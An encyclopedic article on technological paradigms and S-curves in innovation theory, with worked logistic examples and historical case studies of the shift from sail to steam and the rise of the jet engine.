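# Technological Paradigms and Successive S-Curves in the History of Innovation and AI Research

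## Kuhn's paradigms, Dosi's trajectories and Foster's S-curves

A paradigm is the shared set of solutions that practitioners in a field copy, problems they accept and methods they use. According to several theories of innovation, progress within one paradigm follows an S-curve, with performance rising slowly, then fast, then slowly again. The returns to research, meaning the improvement from each additional unit of research effort, grow at first and shrink later. They rise again when the field moves to a new paradigm, and this renewed rise is a reset. Historians and economists have looked for the pattern in steamships, aircraft engines and chip-making. Researchers have also looked for it in artificial intelligence (AI), which has changed its main approach more than once, and in 2026 they disagree about whether AI's current run of progress will soon level off.

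Most of the vocabulary comes from three people. Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian of science, made "paradigm" a common word in 1962. The economist Giovanni Dosi applied it to technology in 1982, and Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, presented the S-curve to managers in 1986. Their accounts differ on what ends a period of growth, and therefore on whether anyone could foresee the end, though later writers often conflate them.

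### Kuhn's cycle

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, first published in 1962, Kuhn (1996) called the everyday work of a mature field "normal science". Its practitioners agree on some past achievement, such as Newton's mechanics, and spend their careers extending it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, the paradigm provides scientists with both their puzzles and the tools for solving them. Kuhn called these problems puzzles because, like a crossword, they have rules and an answer, and people who fail to finish a crossword blame themselves rather than the crossword. Researchers in normal science likewise know roughly what they ought to find. The study outline *Thomas Kuhn's Structure of Scientific Revolutions* stresses that by confining attention to a small set of esoteric problems, a paradigm lets scientists study them in a depth they would otherwise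 never reach.

Kuhn used the term "anomalies" for puzzles that resist solution, and a science can live with many of them for decades. A crisis begins when scientists lose confidence that the paradigm can ever resolve the ones that worry them most. A revolution follows only if a rival paradigm takes over, and a crisis can also end with the old paradigm still in place.

It is hard to tell in advance whether an anomaly will be explained within the existing theory or become evidence for a new one. When Uranus strayed from the path predicted by Newton's theory, astronomers looked for an unknown planet and in 1846 found Neptune close to its calculated position, a triumph for Newton's mechanics. They also searched for an unknown planet to explain a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but found none. The discrepancy remained unexplained until 1915, when Einstein's general relativity accounted for it,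 and it became evidence for the theory that succeeded Newton's. An astronomer in 1860, knowing how Neptune had been found, had good reason to expect that Mercury's anomaly would be resolved the same way.

Kuhn also argued that successive paradigms are "incommensurable", meaning that they lack a common measure. Scientists on either side of a revolution may disagree about which problems matter and what a good answer looks like. This makes it hard to draw an old and a new paradigm as two curves on the same chart, because the curves need a shared vertical axis.

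Kuhn's cycle is disputed even as an account of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* reports disagreement over what a revolution in Kuhn's strict sense would be and whether one has ever happened, although many analysts accept that science has had some revolutionary developments. Economists borrowed the cycle to describe technologies, but whether technologies follow it has to be settled from the history of technologies.

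### Dosi's technological paradigms

Dosi asked where new technology comes from. Economists had two standard answers. On the demand-pull view, firms adopt whichever available techniques the market wants. On the technology-push view, science advances and products follow, with economic conditions playing little part. According to the STEPS Centre's summary in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, Dosi rejected both views as one-sided and argued that technical progress comes from the interaction of technical and economic factors.

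Dosi (1982), in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, based his account of that interaction on Kuhn's idea of a paradigm. *Technological Regimes*, a later study, quotes his definition of a technological paradigm as "a pattern of solution to selected technological problems", based on selected principles from natural science and on selected materials. The repetition of "selected" matters because a paradigm also excludes other problems, principles and materials. An engineer who worked on petrol engines in the 1960s inherited a list of accepted problems (knocking, wear, fuel per mile), the thermodynamics and metallurgy to apply to them, and a habit of not considering batteries.

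Within a paradigm, technology improves along a trajectory, the path of ordinary progress that the paradigm makes possible and favours. Engines that become lighter and more powerful are an example. Movement along a trajectory corresponds closely to Kuhn's normal science, and the much rarer founding of a new trajectory corresponds to a revolution.

Dosi's later work with Richard Nelson offers an explanation for why firms stay on a trajectory when something better may lie elsewhere. In *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*, Dosi and Nelson (2009) argue that much technical knowledge is tacit, meaning that skilled people can do things they cannot fully explain. Anyone can copy information at almost no cost, but reproducing a working process in another plant is slow and expensive, sometimes even within one company. Tacit knowledge is specific to firms and products,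 and it accumulates through making and using things. Dosi and Nelson quote Bernard de Mandeville, who in 1714 attributed the splendour of a first-rate warship to generations of builders of ordinary ability. Each builder improved the ship in front of them without surveying every possible ship, and for people in that position the next step in the same direction is usually cheaper than the first step in another.

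This explains persistence well but not decline, because nothing in it forces the returns to research on a trajectory to fall by any particular point. In Dosi's view, one paradigm replaces another through selection by economic and institutional forces: prices, profits, the interests of existing firms and the priorities of governments. Cimoli and Dosi later described technologies, firms and institutions as evolving together. Because economic and institutional forces have no fixed outcome, Dosi offered no mathematical model to predict the next paradigm, as the STEPS Centre notes. Dosi also conceded that the likeness between science and technology might be loose.

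### Foster's curve and its limits

Foster was willing to predict. His 1986 book, *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*, plots the performance of a technology against the effort that people have put into improving it. Gans, Kearney and colleagues (2020), in *Choosing Technology*, explain the shape as a combination of Dosi's trajectories with an older literature on how firms manage research. At the start engineers explore. They run experiments, hit dead ends and learn what the technology can do, and measured performance barely moves. Then they exploit what they have learned, and each unit of effort brings a larger gain than the last. The curve passes its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down, and the gains shrink as the technology nears its physical or architectural limits. (Others leave out the slow start: Ayres (1987), in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*,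 puts returns at their highest just after a breakthrough and has them fall from there to the next barrier.)

The claim that S-curves help with forecasting depends on the ceiling, the level that the curve approaches but does not pass. If physics sets the ceiling, a manager can work it out while the technology is still improving. *Technology Dynamics* (Murray, 2008), a lecture for business students at MIT, gives as examples wind power for sailing ships, copper wire capacity for telecommunications and electron speed for semiconductors. A firm that knows its ceiling can compare it with present performance and move its research money before the returns collapse. Foster thought that established firms usually fail to do this and lose to attackers who start on the next curve.

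Tyre cord, the fabric that reinforces a rubber tyre, was one of Foster's main examples. Manufacturers moved from cotton to rayon and then to nylon and polyester, and Foster treated each fibre as a separate curve of performance against cumulative research spending. Cotton was limited partly by heat. When the first rayon-cord tyres for passenger cars went on sale, Time magazine reported that the inside of a tyre at 50 or 60 miles an hour often reached 220°F. Cotton weakens as it heats, while rayon grows stronger up to about 175°F, and at 200°F rayon had about 45% more tensile strength than cotton. The makers said that four plies of rayon were as sturdy as six of cotton, though they charged more for the tyres. American output of continuous rayon yarn later fell, from 393 million pounds in 1961 to 268 million in 1970, and USITC, the American trade commission, linked the industry's troubles to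 the spread of polyester and other synthetic fibres. Those totals include yarn for clothing and household goods, and they measure how much rayon people bought, so they are evidence that a successor displaced rayon but not that research on rayon had stopped yielding improvements.

That requires figures on effort, which Murray gives for phthalic anhydride, a chemical used in paints and soft plastics. Between 1940 and 1958, scientists at Allied Chemical, Monsanto, Chevron and other companies spent about 100 man-years on better ways of making it from naphthalene, and performance improved steadily. From 1958 to 1972 they spent another 70 man-years and achieved little, and progress with naphthalene eventually stopped.

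Any chemist with a table of atomic weights could have calculated the ceiling in 1940. A molecule of naphthalene has ten carbon atoms and a molecule of phthalic anhydride has eight, so the process wastes two carbons per molecule. A rival raw material, orthoxylene, has only eight carbons. A pound of naphthalene can yield at most about 1.2 pounds of product, and a pound of orthoxylene about 1.4. But nobody could have used this calculation to predict when to switch. Until the early 1960s orthoxylene cost about 20% more than naphthalene, which cancelled its advantage, and it caught up only when advances in oil refining made more of it available. The case therefore supports Foster on the limit and Dosi on the timing, since the date of the change depended on another industry and could not be read from the naphthalene curve.

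A ceiling can also come from a particular design, which makes it harder to call physical. Early disposable nappies held liquid in a core of absorbent fluff, and Murray describes how making them more absorbent also made them much bulkier, both on the baby and on the shop shelf. Inventors patented superabsorbent polymers in 1966, and manufacturers began using them in nappies in 1974. This changed the trade-off and began a long run of improvement. Before 1974, an analyst might have mistaken the limit of fluff for the natural limit of disposable nappies.

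Gans and colleagues take this criticism furthest. They see a paradox in how managers use the curve. If the S-shape is a fact of nature, strategy should matter little, but the shape is usually explained by firms exploring first and exploiting later, which is itself a strategy. They instead treat the curve as an envelope of possible outcomes, with each firm's choices determining its path, and conclude that strategy limits long-run performance more than physics does.

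They illustrate this with two electric-car companies that both bet on lithium-ion batteries. Better Place took the batteries of the late 2000s as they were and built stations where drivers could swap an empty one for a full one. It sold fewer than 1,500 cars and went into liquidation in 2013, after investors had put in more than $1 billion. Tesla began with an expensive sports car, kept working on the batteries and reached a mainstream model by 2018. The cost of lithium-ion batteries fell by 90% between 2010 and 2018.

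The comparison is good evidence that firms on the same trajectory can fare very differently, but weaker evidence about the technology's limits. Lithium-ion batteries were still improving fast throughout the period, so a physical limit could not have stopped either company. Two firms also provide little evidence about a whole industry, where other companies can keep advancing the technology after one makes a mistake.

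### The logistic curve

An S-curve can have many formulas. The most common is the logistic curve:

y(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here y is performance and t is time, or cumulative effort in Foster's version. L is the ceiling. The midpoint, t0, is where y reaches half of L, and on this curve it is also the inflection point. The growth rate k sets how steep the rise is, so the climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/k units of t. The formula makes the curve symmetric about its midpoint, but the progress of real technologies need not be.

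The slope at any moment equals k × y × (1 − y/L). When y is small, the last factor is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential, at the rate k. As y nears L, that factor approaches zero and growth slows to almost nothing. The textbook chapter *Growth Models* compares this with linear growth, which adds the same amount in each period, and exponential growth, which adds the same percentage. Unlike a logistic forecast, forecasts from those two models have no upper bound. Well before the midpoint, though, the logistic curve is almost the same as L × exp(−k × t0) × exp(kt). The ceiling L and midpoint t0 appear there only in the product L × exp(−k × t0), so a high ceiling with a late midpoint fits the early data as well as a low ceiling with an early one.

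To illustrate the returns, suppose an old technology has a ceiling of 100 points and its successor has a ceiling of 300. Both have a k of 1 and reach their midpoint after four units of effort.

| Units of effort on that technology | Old: performance | Old: gain from last unit | Successor: performance | Successor: gain from last unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | – | 5.4 | – |
| 1 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 14.2 | 8.8 |
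| 2 | 11.9 | 7.2 | 35.8 | 21.5 |
| 3 | 26.9 | 15.0 | 80.7 | 44.9 |
| 4 | 50.0 | 23.1 | 150.0 | 69.3 |
| 5 | 73.1 | 23.1 | 219.3 | 69.3 |
| 6 | 88.1 | 15.0 | 264.2 | 44.9 |
| 7 | 95.3 | 7.2 | 285.8 | 21.5 |
| 8 | 98.2 | 2.9 | 294.6 | 8.8 |

The gain from each unit of effort on the old technology rises from 2.9 points to 23.1, then falls back to 2.9. If the field has spent six units on it and reached 88.1 points, a seventh would add 7.2. Switching to the successor resets the returns, so the seventh unit would add 8.8 points there and the eighth would add 21.5.

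After its first unit of effort, the successor's performance is 14.2, far below what customers already have. The crossover, when a successor overtakes the older technology on a stated measure, comes after slightly more than three units. Until then, a sensible buyer keeps the old product and a sceptic can point to the gap. Someone who measures only performance will date the change much later than someone who measures returns.

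### Effort, time and adoption

People often conflate three different S-curves. Foster's plots a technology's performance against research effort. Most published charts use years instead of effort, because figures for research effort are hard to find. The third kind plots the number of users over time.

Plotting performance against time gives the same picture as plotting it against effort only if effort is constant. When effort is growing fast, an annual chart can completely hide the bend in an S-curve. For example, if the field puts one unit of effort into the table's old technology in the first year, two in the second and five in the third, performance rises from 1.8 to 4.7, then to 26.9, then to 98.2. The yearly gains of 2.9, 22.2 and 71.3 points show no sign of slowing, but in the fourth year no amount of effort can add even two points.

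Rising effort can also keep a trend going for a long time if there is no ceiling nearby. Suppose that each doubling of cumulative effort adds ten points, and that cumulative effort doubles every year. Performance then rises by a steady ten points a year despite diminishing returns, with each unit of effort adding half as much as it did the year before. How long the trend lasts depends on how long the budget can keep doubling, which depends more on money and people than on the technology.

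In Murray's chart of the tools that send measurements up from a drill bit, the horizontal axis is labelled "R&D effort" but marked in product generations of about three years each. The axis therefore measures time rather than effort, unless every generation cost about the same to develop.

The drug industry shows how much an apparent S-curve can depend on the choice of figures. From 1996 to 2005 American approvals of new drugs fell while research spending climbed, which looks like the top of an S-curve. Murray disputed this reading. Approvals in the mid-1990s had been unusually high, in part because the regulator was clearing a backlog. The spending figures included years of inflation in the price of biomedical research. A count of new drugs also leaves out new uses for existing ones, which bring in a large share of the revenue from many medicines. Murray saw the industry as midway through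 a switch from chemistry to biology, on the flat early stretch of a new curve, and advised patience. The advice may have been sound, but a successor that will fail also has a flat early stretch, so the same argument can excuse almost any disappointing decade.

Adoption curves record how many people or firms use a technology, and a simple mechanism can explain their logistic shape. If people take up a product after meeting someone who already has it, the rate of new adoptions depends on the number of users multiplied by the number of non-users, which is the slope equation above. Performance curves have no such simple mechanism, and the logistic is mostly a convenient shape for them. An adoption curve reaches its ceiling when everyone who wants the product has it, which can happen while the product is still improving rapidly. Adoption can also surge without any technical advance, for example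 when a raw material becomes cheaper. Sales figures are therefore poor evidence about returns to research, though writers on S-curves routinely use them that way.

### What the theories dispute

Foster, Kuhn and Dosi disagree most sharply about what ends growth within a paradigm. Foster thought growth ends at a ceiling fixed by physics. Kuhn had no such ceiling, since normal science can continue as long as its practitioners find puzzles they can solve, and it ends when they lose confidence in the paradigm and a rival arrives. For Dosi, a paradigm can lose its place well before it reaches any physical limit, because prices shift or a government changes its priorities, and it can survive near its limit if no alternative is profitable.

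They therefore differ on when the search for a successor begins. Kuhn thought that trouble comes first and makes scientists willing to look at alternatives. Foster expected attackers to move while the defender's product was still better, as they would have to in the table above. Dosi left the order open. Historical evidence can help decide between these views, because we can often find out whether work on the successor began before or after progress in the older technology slowed.

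In practice, the three differ most on timing. Kuhn gave no means of dating a revolution in advance, and Dosi declined to offer one. Foster's method is meant to give warning, but the case of phthalic anhydride suggests that even a correct limit may leave the date of the crossover very uncertain. Murray, who teaches the curve to managers, tells them it is "not a magic forecasting tool" and recommends it as a way to start a discussion.

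Four questions follow for any technology or field of research. Do returns to research within a paradigm fall when measured against effort as well as time? Does a successor restore those returns, or does it merely start from a different place? Does the successor arise from a failure of the old approach, a discovery from outside, or a change in what buyers and funders want? Could anyone have predicted when the change would come, using only what was known beforehand?

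## Sailing ships and steamships: a successor that won one route at a time

Steamships took most of the nineteenth century to replace sailing ships. Robert Fulton found the first market for steamboats in 1807, carrying passengers on the Hudson River, and sailing ships still competed for cargo on the longest ocean routes in the early 1890s. Historians have reconstructed the running costs of both kinds of ship on many of the routes in between, which gives unusually direct evidence of when a new technology overtakes an old one and whether the old one has stopped improving by then.

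### Coal in place of cargo

Sailing ships used the wind for free, while steamers needed coal, which cost money and took up space that could have held paying cargo. According to *Break-Even Distance between Sail and Steam, 1850-1890*, which adapts figures from William Bernstein's history of trade, an 1855 steamer crossing the Atlantic needed about 40% of its cargo space for coal and would have lost money on the voyage.

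A simple model shows how coal limits distance. Suppose a steamer can carry K tons of coal and cargo together. It burns c tons of coal per mile, at a price of p per ton, and costs a per mile in wages and capital. On a voyage of d miles without refuelling, it has room for K − c × d tons of cargo, so its cost per ton-mile is (a + p × c) / (K − c × d), which rises with distance. If sail costs w per ton-mile on a voyage of any length, the two are equal at the break-even distance:

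d* = (K − a/w) / c − p/w

Halving c, the coal burned per mile, more than doubles this distance. Cheaper coal also lengthens it, but coal would take up room in the hold even if it were free. Anything that makes sail cheaper lowers w and shortens the distance.

With 1,000 tons of capacity, the steamer of 1855 would have carried 400 tons of coal and 600 of cargo. An engine that burned half as much coal would have raised the cargo to 800 tons, a third more, and halved the fuel bill. In a chapter of Fischer and Panting's (1985) *Change and Adaptation in Maritime History*, the economic historian Knick Harley measured the two benefits separately for freight rates from Bombay between the early 1870s and the early 1890s. He found that the space and lifting capacity freed by better engines mattered somewhat more than the money saved on coal.

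### How the break-even distance grew

The compound engine did the most to save coal. It uses steam twice, first at high pressure in a small cylinder and then at lower pressure in a larger one. Factories and mines had such engines early in the century, but at sea engineers condensed the used steam by injecting salt water, which left deposits in the machinery. Geels (2001), in *Technological transitions as evolutionary reconfiguration processes*, describes how they avoided this with a surface condenser, which keeps the steam in tubes and the sea water outside them. In 1854 a ship with such an engine crossed the Atlantic on about 3¼ pounds of coal per horsepower per hour, when other marine engines needed 4 to 4½. Poor boilers held the engine back for another decade. Typical steam pressures rose from about 20 pounds per square inch in the 1850s to 60 by 1866, and Pascali (2014), in *The Wind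 of Change*, reports that the average British steamship's coal consumption per horsepower fell by more than half between 1855 and 1870.

Harley estimated when steam became competitive with sail for bulk cargo on each of the main routes:

| Approximate date | Trade | Distance in miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1855 | Northern Europe | 500 |
| 1865 | Mediterranean fruit and cotton | up to 3,000 |
| 1870 | North Atlantic grain | 3,000 |
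| 1870 | Bombay | 6,200 by the Suez Canal, 11,500 by the Cape |
| 1875 | New Orleans cotton | 5,000 |
| 1880 | Calcutta | 8,200 by the canal, 11,500 by the Cape |
| 1895 | Grain and ore from the American west coast | 13,500 to San Francisco |

These dates are based partly on cost calculations and partly on which ships were used on each route, so they are not a pure test of the cost model.

Steam and sail were close in cost. *Coal and Canvas* (Kaukiainen, 2004) gives Harley's figures for steam in the early 1870s as £100 per million ton-miles on a 1,000-mile voyage, £111 on 5,000 miles and £114 on 10,000. *From Sail to Steam* (Galofré-Vilà, Bogart and Álvarez-Palau, 2025) puts the cost of sail in the same model at about £106. A straight line between the first two steam figures reaches £106 at about 3,200 miles, which fits the table. But steam's cost rose so slowly with distance that a 1% change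 in the cost of either technology would move the break-even point by almost 400 miles. Someone who knew the engines well in 1872 could have predicted that steam would take over longer routes and still have been wrong by years about any particular route.

Coaling stations offered a way round the limit, since a ship that could refuel on the way needed room only for enough coal to reach the next station. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues quote Harley's judgement that the stations helped only slightly for most of the period. One reason was the expense of stocking them. *The Collier Problem* points out that early steamers were too inefficient to deliver coal to distant stations economically, so sailing ships did it. A steamer that refuelled far from the mines saved hold space but had to buy coal that had been expensive to ship there. The route to Australia also had few suitable sites for stations. The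 designers of the *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, tried to do without them by building a ship six times larger than any other, big enough to carry its own coal to Australia. It never made money, because there were too few passengers, cargoes and docks for a ship of that size.

The Suez Canal, which opened at the end of 1869, cut the voyage from Britain to Bombay from about 11,500 miles to 6,200, but only for steamers, because winds in the canal were too light and variable for sailing ships. On Harley's figures, a steamer still cost about 5% more per ton-mile than a sailing ship on a voyage of that length, but it covered only 54% of the distance. A five-year boom in steamer orders followed. The new voyage was twice as long as any that ordinary cargo steamers had made before, which made fuel economy more valuable, and owners adopted the compound engine almost universally.

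Even so, sailing ships going round the Cape made up about a third of the tonnage arriving in Britain from Bombay and Sind through the 1870s. Harley thought that even without the canal, steamers with compound engines would have spread through the world's trades by the late 1870s. If he was right, the canal brought the change forward by several years, and nobody could have predicted when it would open from a curve of engine performance.

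### Different dates for different cargoes

Steamships won passengers, perishable goods and mail much earlier than bulk cargo, because these customers would pay extra for speed while bulk shippers chose the cheapest ship. From 1838 the British government subsidised steamship companies to carry overseas mail. Letters between London and Bombay had taken an average of 108 days by sailing ship in 1824–32. By 1840 they took 39 days by rail and steamer, with an overland stage through Egypt. Geels argues that the subsidies let engineers experiment with propellers, iron hulls and better engines at a time when ocean steamers could not have covered their costs by carrying freight.

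Rich passengers moved to steamers in the 1850s, and poor ones followed quickly. Steamers carried 45% of European emigrants in 1863 and 81% in 1866. In 1866 Alfred Holt sent the steamer *Agamemnon* to China by way of the Cape, with a compound engine that burned 40% less fuel than earlier ones. Tea lost quality on a long voyage, so merchants paid a premium for fast delivery, and Holt's ships competed successfully with the tea clippers. Steamers still could not compete with sailing ships for ordinary bulk cargo beyond about 3,000 miles.

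National totals also give different dates for the changeover. Pascali finds that in 1869 British steamers leaving English ports on international voyages exceeded British sailing ships in tonnage for the first time. Yet steamers made up only 16.6% of the British fleet's registered tonnage that year, and 31.3% in 1874. The figures are compatible if a steamer on a short route left port many times in the time a sailing ship took to go to Australia and back. Shipyards changed over abruptly, with sail falling from more than two-thirds of the tonnage built in the 1860s to 15% in the early 1870s. Graham (1956), in *The Ascendancy of the Sailing Ship, 1850-1885*, nevertheless placed the great days of sail between 1880 and 1885.

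World trade was growing fast enough to make that possible. As steamers took the shorter and more urgent trades, owners of sailing ships turned to carrying Californian wheat, Australian wool, Chilean nitrate, and jute and rice from India and Burma. By the end of the 1880s they had only the round-the-world trade and the routes to Australia and the west coast of the Americas left. An owner could lose every customer to steam and still find work for the fleet, so the number of sailing ships in use is a poor guide to how well sail was competing.

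### Nearly 70,000 voyages to Barcelona

Speed mattered even for cheap cargo, because a faster ship makes more voyages a year and so spreads its wages and capital cost over more goods. But a faster steamer also burns more coal. In Harley's model, coal consumption per mile rises with the square of speed. On a 1,000-mile voyage around 1872, a steamer cost more per ton-mile than a sailing ship at 5 knots, but less at 6 or 7 knots.

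To measure the advantage, Galofré-Vilà and colleagues collected 69,846 voyages from the shipping news in the daily *Diario de Barcelona*, at roughly five-year intervals from 1795 to 1915. The entries usually give the type of ship, port of departure, captain's surname, cargo and travel time. Because steamers may have worked easier routes or had better captains, the researchers compared voyages from the same port, allowing for the month and year, and in some versions for the captain's surname too. For example, captains named Llopis made 129 voyages from València, 99 by steam and 30 by sail. They estimated that steam cut travel time by about 70%.

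Owners may still have put steamers where speed was most valuable, so the researchers used the break-even distance to deal with this. Engines improved for reasons unrelated to Barcelona, and each improvement made steam more likely on longer routes. They predicted which voyages would be by steam from the changing effect of distance from year to year, then estimated the time saved from this predicted use of steam alone. Across 30,952 direct voyages from European ports between 1840 and 1915, steam lowered the natural logarithm of travel time by 0.949, which means a steamer took about 39% as long as a sailing ship.

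The method assumes that nothing else shortened long voyages relative to short ones over the same decades. Better charts of winds and currents might have done so, though they probably mattered less around the Mediterranean than on the oceans. The study is a preliminary draft, and its estimate is well above the 36% that Pascali found in later work on ships along the Canadian coast, so the size of the saving evidently depends on the waters. There is less doubt that the saving was important. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues calculate that a steamer with no speed advantage would have had total costs about 125% higher, because wages and capital made up half of total costs.

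In the Barcelona data, travel times varied more by steam than by sail relative to the average voyage, although historians often credit steamers with more regular passages. But steam saved more time in December and January than in other months, because sailing ships slowed down while steamers kept their usual speed.

### The sailing-ship effect

Shipping by sail kept getting cheaper, but it lost routes to steam because steam improved faster. Harley found that freight rates for grain sent from San Francisco by sail fell 4.3% a year between 1873 and 1890, more than halving, while rates from Bombay by steam fell 5.7% a year. Almost half of each decline came from cheaper ships and other inputs, and much of that reflected the general fall in prices at the time. But sailing ships also became larger and lighter, and wire rope and better rigging let them sail with crews a fifth smaller.

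Many writers go further and credit steam with causing the improvement. They call this the "sailing-ship effect", the claim that a threatened technology improves faster because of the threat. Rickard's *The Sailing Ship Effect* repeats the popular version, that sailing ships improved more in the 50 years after the steamship appeared than in the previous 300. *The "sailing-ship effect" as a technological principle* (De Liso, Arima and Filatrella, 2021) defines the effect more strictly, as improvement that people intentionally seek in the old technology as the new one emerges. If the effect is common, a late burst of progress in an old technology could be a sign that a new one threatens it, and an S-curve fitted to the old technology's earlier record would underestimate its ceiling.

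Mendonça (2013), in *The “sailing ship effect”*, reexamined the case that gave the effect its name and found no sign of it. Sailing merchant ships modernised before steam became an effective competitor. Other evidence fits this timing. Kelly, Ó Gráda and Solar found that losses of British ships on ocean routes halved between the 1780s and the 1820s, when steamboats rarely left the rivers. American builders developed fast clippers to evade patrols and carry opium and tea. British builders put iron into sailing ships largely for reasons that didn't depend on steam, since long timbers were scarce and expensive and wooden hulls were nearing a practical limit of 275 to 300 feet.

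In a later study, *Leader-follower dynamics in real historical time*, Damásio and Mendonça (2022) tested whether growth in the average tonnage of British sailing ships helped to predict growth in that of steamships a year later, and vice versa, using annual data from 1865 to 1914. A standard linear test found no link in either direction. They then sorted each year's growth into five classes, from very slow to very fast, and used a model that allows non-linear links between them. In this model, past changes in steamship size helped to predict changes in sailing-ship size, but the reverse effect was not statistically significant.

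This is weak evidence for the sailing-ship effect. The series has only 50 annual observations, and the estimate for sail's influence on steam was at least as large, though less precise. Average tonnage is also a flawed measure of improvement, because it can rise even if nobody builds a better ship. When steamers took over the short routes, owners had less use for small sailing vessels, and scrapping them would raise the average size of the rest. In the Barcelona records, the average sailing vessel grew from 47 tons in 1825 to 175 in 1915, but sailing speeds hardly changed.

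The dispute is still open. De Liso, Arima and Filatrella (2023), in *Is the “sailing-ship effect” misnamed?*, reanalysed the contest between sail and steam statistically and concluded, against Mendonça, that the effect did occur. The question is hard to settle partly because any test of "before or after" needs a date at which steam became a serious rival, and that date depends on the trade. It was about 1855 in the North Sea, but some 40 years later in the California grain trade.

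## Piston engines and jet engines: a successor sought before the old technology stalled

The order of events is much clearer for aircraft engines. In 1928 Frank Whittle, a 21-year-old cadet in Britain's Royal Air Force, wrote a thesis on the future of aircraft design. The engineer Feilden recounts that Whittle was already thinking of speeds of 500 mph at great heights. The world airspeed record was then 319 mph, and racing pilots were breaking it almost every year. Whittle applied for a patent on a jet engine in 1930 and ran one in 1937, while piston aircraft kept getting faster.

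### What piston engines could still do

Between the mid-1920s and the mid-1940s, the power of piston aircraft engines rose from 350 to 3,500 horsepower, and top speeds rose from 200 to 400 mph (De Liso, Filatrella and colleagues, 2019, *Cold numbers*). Airliners kept improving for longer. *Scaling Trajectories in Civil Aircraft (1913-1997)* (Frenken and Leydesdorff, 2010) compares the Douglas DC-3 of 1936 with the DC-7 of 1956, which also had piston engines. Over those 20 years, speed doubled, and range and maximum take-off weight grew fivefold.

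Each additional horsepower was adding less speed, though, well before speeds stopped rising. Drag rises roughly with the square of speed, and the power an aircraft needs is drag multiplied by speed, so power rises roughly with the cube of speed. Ten times the horsepower should therefore give about 2.15 times the speed, which is close to what engineers achieved. An aircraft of the same shape and weight, flying at the same height, would have needed almost twice as much power, or some 6,800 horsepower, to go from 400 to 500 mph.

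### Propellers near the speed of sound

In the 1920s aerodynamics became a mathematical science, and its specialists began to ask what would happen as aircraft approached the speed of sound, about 770 mph at sea level. According to De Liso and colleagues, the specialists concluded that propellers would stop working normally near that speed, although the fastest aircraft at the time flew about half as fast.

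The tips of a propeller reach the speed of sound long before the aircraft does, because they rotate as well as move forward. If the aircraft flies at speed u and the tips rotate at speed r, the tips move through the air at √(u² + r²). For a propeller ten feet across that turns 1,500 times a minute, r is about 535 mph. Its tips reach the speed of sound at sea level when the aircraft flies at about 550 mph. In the cold air at 40,000 feet, where sound travels at about 660 mph, they reach it when the aircraft flies at only 385 mph. Once the tips pass the speed of sound, shock waves form on the blades, and *Innovation in civil jet aviation* (2006) notes that efficiency falls rapidly. Designers can turn the propeller more slowly, but it then needs larger or more blades to absorb the same power.

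Whittle's own argument began with the low density of air at high altitude. The consulting engineer M. L. Bramson checked the argument in an October 1935 report for possible investors, reprinted in Engineering Case Library's *This Must Be Done! (B)*. At 69,000 feet the air is one-sixteenth as dense as at sea level. An aircraft's most economical speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the air density. An aircraft that flies most economically at 125 mph near the ground would therefore do so at 125 × √16 = 500 mph at that height, with no more drag. A piston engine would get too little air there, and a supercharger large enough to supply it would use too much of the engine's power. Even with enough power, the propeller would have to be impossibly large.

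Whittle proposed a turbojet. It compresses air, burns fuel in it and passes the hot gas through a turbine, which drives the compressor. The gas then leaves through a nozzle as a fast jet and pushes the aircraft forward. If the aircraft flies at speed u and the jet leaves at speed v, the share of the jet's added energy that does useful work is:

2u / (u + v)

In Bramson's example, the aircraft's speed u was 733 feet per second (500 mph) and the exhaust speed v was 2,320 feet per second, which gives a propulsive efficiency of 48%. The engine converted about 36% of the heat in its fuel into motion of the gas, so its overall efficiency was about 17%. At sea level and 125 mph, overall efficiency was only 4.5%. A jet is therefore inefficient in a slow aircraft, but its efficiency rises over the same range of speeds in which a propeller's falls.

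### Presumptive anomaly

The historian Edward Constant built a theory of technological change on this episode, first in a 1973 article and then in his 1980 book, *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution*. He called the problem with propellers a "presumptive anomaly", which arises when science indicates that the present technology will fail under some future conditions, or that a radically different one would do much better. De Liso and colleagues quote Constant's summary: "No functional failure exists; an anomaly is presumed to exist; hence presumptive anomaly."

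Kuhn's anomalies are failures that scientists have already observed. In his chapter *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, he wrote that discovery begins when scientists recognise that nature has violated the expectations their paradigm gave them. Astronomers could measure the error in Mercury's orbit, but in 1928 nobody knew of an aircraft that had failed because its propeller neared the speed of sound. Kuhn's crisis also needs a community that has lost confidence, whereas Constant's mechanism needs only a few people who trust a calculation.

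Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost* (1982) describes dissatisfaction with piston engines as widespread by 1935, when three people in Britain, Germany and the United States had independently reached the idea of a jet. If so, the case would be closer to a crisis. But the engine makers were not acting on any such dissatisfaction. Meher-Homji, in *The Historical Evolution of Turbomachinery*, points out that no major engine manufacturer initiated the turbojet in Britain or Germany. Hans von Ohain, a German physicist, developed his with the aircraft builder Heinkel and demonstrated jet propulsion in early 1937, but German engine firms were still sceptical two years later.

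Their scepticism concerned the gas turbine more than the propeller. Whittle described the early rejections in a 1945 lecture, *The Whittle Jet Propulsion Gas Turbine*. Engineers knew that at the temperatures turbine blades could withstand, the compressor and losses would consume most of the turbine's work. The Air Ministry turned Whittle down in 1930 because of these practical difficulties, as did the firms he approached, and he let his patent lapse.

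Whittle thought that compressors and turbines could become much more efficient, and he saw that aircraft suited them unusually well. The cold air at high altitude increases the useful work from a given maximum temperature, and the aircraft's speed does some of the compression. The turbine only has to drive the compressor, so the rest of the expansion takes place in the nozzle and avoids the turbine's losses. Bramson recalled that this last point overcame his doubts.

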